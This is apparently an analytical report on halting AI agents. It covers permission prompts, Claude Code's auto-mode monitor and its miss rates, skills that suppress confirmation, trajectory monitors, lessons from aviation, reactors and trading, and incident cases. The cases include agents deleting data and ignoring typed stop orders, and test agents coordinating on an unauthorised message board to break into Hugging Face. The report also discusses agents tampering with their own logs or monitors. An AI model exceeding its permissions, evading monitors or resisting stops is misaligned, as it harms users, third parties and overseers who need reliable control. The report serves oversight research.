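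Even so, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents mid-task, and 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to save their attention for actions that look risky, as participants in the experiments also said they did. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of people who skim is probably higher.

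Refusing a request may also achieve less than the person thinks. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Refusing a command doesn't show whether the person objects to that command or to the whole approach. The researchers recommend that products let people reject a command or reject the approach as separate choices.

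Many users had removed most of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. For these users, an automated check would replace very little human review.

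### How auto mode decides

Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, as a second model that reviews actions "instead of you". Actions that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The second model reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests, before they run.

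That model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
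|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

*Error rates of auto mode in March 2026.*

The second check therefore cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also let through about one in nine of the overreaching actions the filter had caught. Without the second check, auto mode would have blocked about one in twelve harmless actions, and people would probably have switched it off.

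The 17% figure is rough because it rests on about nine missed actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a monitor may also find harder to notice.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly authorised it to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

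A mistaken block usually leads to one retry. This is close to the case in the earlier comparison where a false stop did only 2 units of harm and letting the machine alone decide when to stop was nearly always best.

The rule that brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session is a crude way to add up evidence over time. Isolated false alarms should seldom trigger it, because if they were independent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to collect twenty. A request for human review therefore probably means either that the agent keeps trying to exceed its authority or that the task involves legitimate work that looks dangerous throughout. People who have learned to ignore single alarms should take these requests more seriously.

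Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise run without any checks. It called the change "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action, because they would be replacing their own judgement with that of a model that is sometimes wrong. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, while non-interactive runs still started with manual approval.

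### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default rests mainly on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

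Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

*Outcomes for the 1,053 dangerous commands.*

The right-hand column is evidence on whether a person and a monitor miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If either could have halted the agent, adding the tester would have reduced missed stops only from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if their errors had been independent. A second judge who reads the same command therefore adds very little, at least when reviewers are as inattentive as these.

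The experiment also gives a first measurement of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Differences between the testers or tasks in long and short sessions could explain some of the decline, but it is steep enough that tiredness or habit probably explains much of it.

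These results are a poor guide to what a careful reviewer can do. The testers were not risking their own files and had no reason to expect danger. People in Yan's experiment read plain descriptions of each action, and they blocked more than half of the overreach when they had to approve every action. A reviewer who refused everything would also have scored 100% in the testers' experiment, and the announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

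Anthropic's evidence from real use also suggests that auto mode leads to less serious harm than manual approval, but this evidence is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The rates could also differ because the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

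The announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false positives alone could explain the figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a block.

Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the evidence came from attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples it had studied. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use. This figure also does not replace the 17% from March, which concerned real overreach.

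In a second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents with planted instructions succeeded under auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without it. This test is less informative about the monitor because the agents themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Whether an agent pauses also depends on text that its user may never have read. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for relevant tasks, and people freely copy one another's skills. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. About one in seventeen contained a line that loosened human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without confirmation or to keep going until the work was done. About 70% of these lines applied in all circumstances,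 rather than only in settings such as automated testing, where no one is present to answer.

Lines that tightened oversight were 2.7 times as common as lines that loosened it, so most skill authors who mention the subject want more human control. But the loosening lines appeared disproportionately in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that run shell commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line. These skills did not also have more tightening lines to offset this. Skills that write to a shared code history were an exception, with twice the odds of containing a tightening line.

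Because people copy skills, one author's decision to skip a confirmation can remove it for thousands of users. Among the families of similar skills that contained lines loosening oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies of such skills. When people edited a copy, 93% of the edited versions left the original's oversight instructions unchanged.

Sanko and Tian studied files rather than agents' behaviour, so their counts don't show how often agents load these skills or obey them. The totals are also approximate. In a test, the program that classified the lines found only 61% of the loosening ones, and it was right about 70% of the lines it labelled as loosening. Some of the loosening lines are probably sensible ways to avoid pointless interruptions. But such lines make records of agents' pauses harder to interpret, because an agent that never asks may be confident or may have loaded an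 instruction not to ask.

### Predicting trouble several steps ahead

Auto mode judges each action just before it runs. A monitor that could recognise where a sequence of actions was heading would give people more time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails them outside the company. Each step might be acceptable alone, but together they leak data.

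One monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It combines these into a risk level, then looks up how often agents at that level, on that type of task, committed a violation within the next few steps. If that probability is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes. The probabilities came from 285 recorded runs of simulated office and technical tasks.

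On another 72 runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

The type of task may explain much of the monitor's success. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), and the monitor did no better. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that they labelled runs without considering what the emails contained, so in some runs labelled as violations, the agent may have properly removed the private details before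 sending.

A few steps' warning may not give a person enough time to decide. If an agent takes five seconds a step, 3.7 steps take less than 20 seconds, about half the time the fastest group of puzzle solvers needed for each decision. Such a warning would be more useful for pausing the agent automatically than for asking someone to confirm a halt while it runs.

Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 may therefore be too low for the agents running under auto mode today. An organisation that relies on a monitor would need to retest it whenever the agent's underlying model changes, using examples of overreach from the organisation's own work if it has enough of them.

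## Experience from aircraft, reactors, rockets and financial markets

Records of AI agents go back only a few years and rarely show whether a halt came in time. For decades, airlines, nuclear plants, launch sites and stock markets have had to decide when to stop an operation. They divide the decision between people and machines differently, depending mainly on how much time there is to decide and how damaging an unnecessary stop would be.

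| Setting | Typical time budget | Who or what orders the halt | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner about to land | About a minute | The pilots | Fuel, delay and a demanding manoeuvre |
| Nuclear reactor | Seconds to hours | An automatic system first, operators later | Lost electricity, often for a day or more |
| Oil refinery | Seconds to hours | Automatic trips, or the operator in charge of the unit | Lost production and a hazardous restart |
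| Rocket in flight | Seconds | Now usually an onboard computer | The rocket and its cargo |
| Automated share trading | Seconds to minutes | Automatic limits, then staff | Missed trades |
| Escalator | Seconds to minutes | Anyone nearby | Possible falls |

### Pilots who land anyway

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, off its path or sinking too quickly when it passes a set height, often 1,000 feet. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb and try again. Pilots go around in about 3% of unstable approaches, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation.

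An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute, the usual limit, reaches the runway one minute after passing 1,000 feet. Pilots can still go around until they switch on reverse thrust after touching down, so they have slightly more than a minute to do so.

The report's estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents seems too high. It assumes that 83% of accidents during approach and landing, which make up 65% of all accidents, were avoidable. But the 83% appears to come from a study of runway excursions only, in which aircraft run off the runway. Those make up about a third of all accidents, so the estimate would fall to about 27%.

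Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they land from an unstable approach instead of going around. Pilots who had done both in the past five years described one or the other, chosen at random. Those describing a landing rated the risk lower, at 2.4 on a six-point scale compared with 4.2 for those describing a go-around. Some of this difference was probably real, because the pilots who went around reported more wind shear, poor visibility and slippery runways. Both groups were also recalling events from about three years earlier and knew how those had turned out.

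Pilots said company pressure had little influence on their decision to land or go around, and colleagues seem to have mattered more. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56% recalled a crew member prompting it, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Many who landed considered their airline's criteria unrealistic, and fewer than half said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

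Managers were often unaware of the problem. In a separate survey of 128 managers, 54 estimated how often their own pilots complied, and their estimates averaged 34%. A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so pilots can comply much more often than 3% of the time.

Full compliance with the present rule, which requires pilots to go around whenever an approach is unstable, might not be desirable, however. About 4,000 in every 100,000 approaches are unstable, and pilots now go around in about 120 of these. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. At that rate, 4,000 go-arounds would produce about 400 such outcomes, though pilots might handle the manoeuvre better if they did it more often. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend criteria that exclude approaches with very little risk. Many airlines'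 data programmes already ignore approaches that break only one criterion, even though the rule requires a go-around.

The study also recommends automatic warnings of unstable approaches as a priority, and suggests they could be the most effective single remedy. The warning is factual, so a junior pilot does not have to challenge the captain's judgement, and it can repeat until the problem is gone. This is a confirm-first arrangement, because the aircraft keeps descending until the pilots act. The study did not test how much such warnings would raise the 3%.

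Under many cockpit procedures, the pilot who is monitoring speaks up only if something is wrong. Silence may then mean that all is well, that this pilot missed the problem, or that they were afraid to mention it. Requiring the pilot to make a call on every approach removes the ambiguity. An AI monitor could similarly report at regular intervals what it has checked, so that a user can distinguish a clean result from a monitor that has stopped working.

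### Thirty minutes for reactor operators

A nuclear reactor has an automatic protection system that compares readings such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits. When a reading passes its limit, the system trips the reactor without needing human approval, inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel continues to give off heat and must be cooled, and operators eventually take over some of this work.

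*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The plant's safety analysis can rely on operators' actions to keep the plant safe only after that period, which begins when the plant signals to the operators that protection is needed.

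Suppose that operators need 15 minutes to work out what has gone wrong and 10 minutes to open the valves that supply water to the reactor. They could finish in 25 minutes, but the analysis assumes that they start at minute 30 and finish at minute 40. If the reactor needs the water by minute 50, the design passes with 10 minutes to spare. If it needs the water by minute 35, the designers should automate the valves, even though the operators would probably have opened them in time. If diagnosis takes 45 minutes, the analysis has to assume that the operators start opening the valves at minute 45 instead of minute 30.

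The 30-minute figure is a convention, and ONR states that it does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. International guidance also gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

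The United States has an industry standard for the same purpose, ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition set simple timing rules for deciding whether operators or automatic systems should start a safety function, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specified the times an action had to meet before an analysis could rely on it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate, validate and track those times.

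The case for putting the machine first depends on the machine being much more reliable than the human operator. *Item B-17*, an evaluation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These were rough figures from the early 1980s, and the NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties. The NRC had been considering whether to require more automation, but closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

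British guidance also treats starting and stopping a safety system differently. Operators may start one before the automatic system does, but they should not be able to turn it off while the plant still needs it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency cooling started by itself about two minutes later. The operators misread the water level and cut back the cooling while the reactor still needed it, and about half of the core melted.

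ONR allows exceptions to the 30 minutes where the decision is easy. A crane driver, for example, is already engaged in the task, can see the few things that might go wrong and always responds by stopping the crane, which is safe. A safety analysis might therefore credit the driver with acting much sooner.

### Who may shut down a refinery

Refineries have automatic trips too, but a small leak may not push any reading past its limit, so a worker may be the first to notice it. California's refinery safety regulation, which took effect in 2017, therefore gives every employee, including contractors' employees, the authority to recommend shutting down a unit because of a hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order it.

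This division makes sense when a false stop is expensive. Shutting down and restarting a refinery unit loses production and has its own dangers, so the regulation does not let everyone on the site order a shutdown. Anyone can raise the alarm, but the person who has to act on it is someone who knows the unit, which this report calls a trusted operator.

California wrote the regulation after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in August 2012. Workers found a leaking pipe and tried to deal with it for more than two hours before it ruptured and released a cloud of vapour that engulfed 19 workers. All of them escaped before or shortly after the vapour caught fire. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The unit had kept running while workers dealt with the leak, even though there was ample time to shut it down and Chevron already had a policy that allowed workers to stop unsafe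 work.

### Rockets with a computer in charge

A rocket that leaves its planned path can reach a populated area within seconds. For decades, officers on the ground tracked rockets in flight and could send a radio command to destroy them. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

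Since 2017, launch companies have increasingly replaced the officer's command with an automated flight termination system. An onboard computer works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and fires explosives if the rocket breaks rules that people wrote and tested before launch. The computer reacts faster than an officer and does not depend on a radio link to the ground. A false stop destroys a working rocket and everything it carries, so the rules have to be precise.

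A halt can be slow even when the decision to halt is fast, as happened in April 2023 when SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time, without a crew. The rocket lost control and began to tumble. SpaceX later reported that the automated system issued the destruct command and the explosives fired as expected, but the rocket did not break up at once. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The rocket was high over the Gulf of Mexico by then and its break-up injured nobody, but near the ground the same delay could have used up all the time available for a halt.

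SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight. Software can have the same fault when an agent receives a stop command but keeps working, as Summer Yue found with her email. A company that measures only how quickly its monitor raises an alarm would miss this delay, so it also has to time how long a running agent takes to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent millions of unwanted orders while processing 212 customer orders. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and the new orders activated old code there that kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities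 and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the trading program and an error in the old code. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to prevent all of the harm by halting. But Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read messages of this type when they arrived.

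After the market opened, senior staff noticed that one account was filling with shares. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers as well. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

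This is a strong case for stop-first. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that the program ran. The program normally handled only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it by mistake for a few minutes would have annoyed customers and lost some business, but probably nothing close to $10 million a minute. To justify a halt, the staff only had to see that something was badly wrong. They could have looked for the cause afterwards.

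An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account receiving the unwanted positions, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they all went into that account at a steady pace, a connected limit would have stopped the program within about a second.

Since 2011, US rules have required brokers with direct access to the market to have systems that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. It cannot reverse completed trades, so it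 would have limited Knight's loss only if someone had used it early.

Exchanges can also halt trading across the whole market. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified. Such a simple rule is acceptable because an unnecessary halt delays trades by only 15 minutes.

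### A stop button anyone can press

Knight's warnings went to a group of people, and none of them acted. Something similar happened in the fatal escalator accident of February 2026, where riders had a marked stop button beside them. Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat.

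According to press reports that Perez cites, two of the riders who passed him pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Those two were willing to help but did not use the button, perhaps because they did not notice it or did not realise that they were allowed to press it. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reported that, after the death, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone may press the button. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advised riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

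On 31 July, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator and she fell. This time another rider pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). The publicity may have helped, but the rider may also have seen the accident happen. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the rider was just ahead of her. The people who passed McCluskey may have come across him only after he had fallen.

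Bystanders often help. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one person intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But giving everyone the authority to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will. A company that lets every employee halt an AI agent therefore still needs a trusted operator, who should practise with the actual control.

### What carries over to AI agents

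None of these fields relies on a person to make a difficult decision within seconds if a machine can make it reliably. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, not much longer than drivers in a simulator needed to take back the wheel. Under the reactor convention, a safety analysis would not count on a user to stop it. Uber's test car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018, would fail the same standard because it depended on a driver to intervene.

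The convention is harder to apply to AI agents because their monitors are much less reliable than reactor controls. The NRC assumed that automatic controls fail a hundredth as often as operators under stress. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, auto mode failed about an eighth as often as the human testers. This result still favours the monitor, at least over inattentive reviewers. But auto mode missed one dangerous command in nine, and a reactor designer would not rely solely on a protection system with that failure rate.

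Reactors, rockets and trading systems also have danger thresholds that instruments can detect. A pressure can be too high regardless of what the operator intended, but deleting a folder is harmful only if the user wanted to keep it. Some limits on AI agents could still work like the one that Knight failed to connect. Without judging what the user meant, software can count the files an agent deletes, the money it spends or the machines it contacts, and pause the agent when the total passes a preset limit. Such a limit might have saved most of Matt Shumer's files, though it would also interrupt legitimate large clean-ups. It would not have helped PocketOS if the agent needed only one command to delete the database.

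Engineers in these fields know in advance what a safe state is. For an aircraft, it is a climb away from the runway, and for a reactor, it is a stopped chain reaction with the cooling still running. An agent editing files on a laptop can usually stop at any moment without doing harm, but one halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable if it stops. Its developers would have to decide beforehand where it can safely pause, or have it keep a complete copy of the records until the move is finished.

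The biggest difference is that an AI agent, unlike a reactor, may be able to interfere with its own oversight. If it can write to its own logs or change its monitor's settings, it may be able to read the inspectors' guidance, alter the readings that operators rely on and give them a plausible reason to ignore an alarm. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable agent could also find ways around an attempt to stop it. The British rule that operators should not be able to cancel a correct safety action would therefore have to cover the agent as well, and the monitor and the means of stopping the agent would have to be on a system that it cannot change.

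## Case reports of AI systems that had to be stopped

Airlines and nuclear plants have to report serious failures to investigators, but most AI failures come to light only if someone publicises them. The best-known collection of these failures is the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs on the model of aviation's incident registers. Perez used it to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. In 187 of those, the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

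### How often anyone stopped the system

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest mechanism to a kill switch, made 32.

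Perez also examined why the system was not stopped in 972 of the incidents. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the rest, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) did not exist. Perez concludes that stopping harmful AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem.

The pattern is different for more autonomous systems. For each level of autonomy, Perez gives the number of incidents, the share that were stopped and the missing element.

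| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an output or reacts to a condition | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

*Incidents by autonomy, calculated from Perez's figures.*

In 47 of the 82 cases (57%) where nobody stopped an agentic system, a stop was available but nobody used it, compared with 26% for the least autonomous systems. Missing authority is the main reason overall, but it explains only five of the agentic cases. This suggests that agents need people or monitors who will use a stop in time, as well as better laws. However, Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power, even if they could not have done so before the harm. The agentic category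 also includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and only six of the 30 agentic cases where the technology to stop the system was missing involved software agents.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems. The difference remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or whether those systems are more dangerous. The difference may also arise because a company can easily suspend a fleet of cars it runs, but nobody can recall a fake video that thousands of people have copied.

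Many of the recorded stops came after people had already been harmed. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that follows a completed harm, so a security robot that ran into a small child counts as unstopped, even though the shopping mall took its robots out of service within days. But Uber's suspension of its test programme after a fatal crash and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes both count as stops. Both may have prevented further deaths, but they came after the reported harm, so the share of incidents in which someone prevented that harm must be lower than 20%.

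The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in five. The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The level of autonomy was among the least reliable classifications, so the table above is only a rough guide.

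The larger problem is that successful stops are less likely to become public than failures. The database accepts near misses, but if a monitor blocks a deletion and nobody loses any files, the event may never be reported. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. Individual cases are more useful for seeing how the time was spent.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

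On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
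| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

For more than four seconds, the software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

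Uber's self-driving software waited a second before braking once it had recognised the danger. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms, and needless hard braking can itself cause a crash. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the system didn't alert the driver. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

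The safety board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep drivers attentive. The decisive human factor was the driver's reliance on a system that had raised no alarm, although the software depended on her to act in an emergency.

An earlier warning might not have been enough. Drivers in the studies of automated driving took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most of them. Immediate braking at that point would have slowed the car but not stopped it before impact. The driver would have had a realistic chance to respond only by already watching the road during the 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the impact.

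The engineers who designed the pause before emergency braking had to consider all the occasions when the software would brake for nothing. The pause looks indefensible in hindsight because this hazard was real. The engineers could have kept most of the pause's benefit by having the software sound the alert or brake gently during it, since neither does as much harm as a needless emergency stop.

### The email agent that did not stop

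No comparable timings are available for the deletion of Summer Yue's email in February 2026, so only the sequence of events is clear. The first sign of trouble was the deletion, which Yue noticed without any alarm from a monitor. The orders she sent from her phone had no effect, and she stopped the system only once she was at her computer.

Lack of means was decisive, because Yue had the authority and decided quickly but had no working control within reach.

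Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily limit what an agent can do. This applies to both the order to stop and Yue's earlier instruction to confirm before acting. A typed "stop" is another message for the agent to interpret, and the agent may not read it until it finishes what it is doing. Killing the agent's process does not require its cooperation. A phone app for supervising agents therefore needs a stop button that either acts on the software running the agent or withdraws the agent's access to the email account.

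The case became famous partly because Yue worked on AI safety. People have no reason to post about agents that obey a typed order to stop, so the incident shows that such orders can fail but not how often. Yue's tests on a small inbox had given her no reason to think she would need the stop control, so the case for testing it is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

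In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

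The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last recorded action about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after staff had cut their network access. Investigators later counted 7,677 actions in the campaign on the Saturday alone, or about one every 11 seconds.

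Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorted through security signals, and a combination of them revealed the break-in. But the alarm does not seem to have reached staff with enough urgency. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their severity during the attack. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says instead that the software did combine the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

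The early probes were also hard to recognise individually. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. A running total such as CUSUM is designed to detect a series of signals that are each too small to trigger escalation.

Delay therefore determined the outcome at Hugging Face, even though its staff had the authority and the means to protect their own systems. They could not stop the agents because they did not know who the agents belonged to. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it had received warnings two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what its monitors detected and its staff noticed.

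| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service the agents had compromised | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and made repairs |
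| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff investigated |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | They blocked the test entirely |

The decision of 27 June was the clearest missed chance to stop the agents. The monitor had worked, and staff had correctly identified both the test and the agents' use of the message board. They had two weeks to act before the agents entered Hugging Face. Perhaps the alert looked like normal behaviour, since the test was meant to see whether agents could break into things. But stopping a research test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so even a modest chance that the agents had gone too far would have justified a pause.

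Staff overruled a correct alarm, so neither delay nor deference to a machine explains that decision well. Unclear authority may have contributed. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can decide to pause or end an activity, and it says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not appreciate the significance of the message board.

The response to the second alert shows how a problem can recur after a halted system is restarted. Staff repaired the weakness they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI had fixed the fault in its system but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for others.

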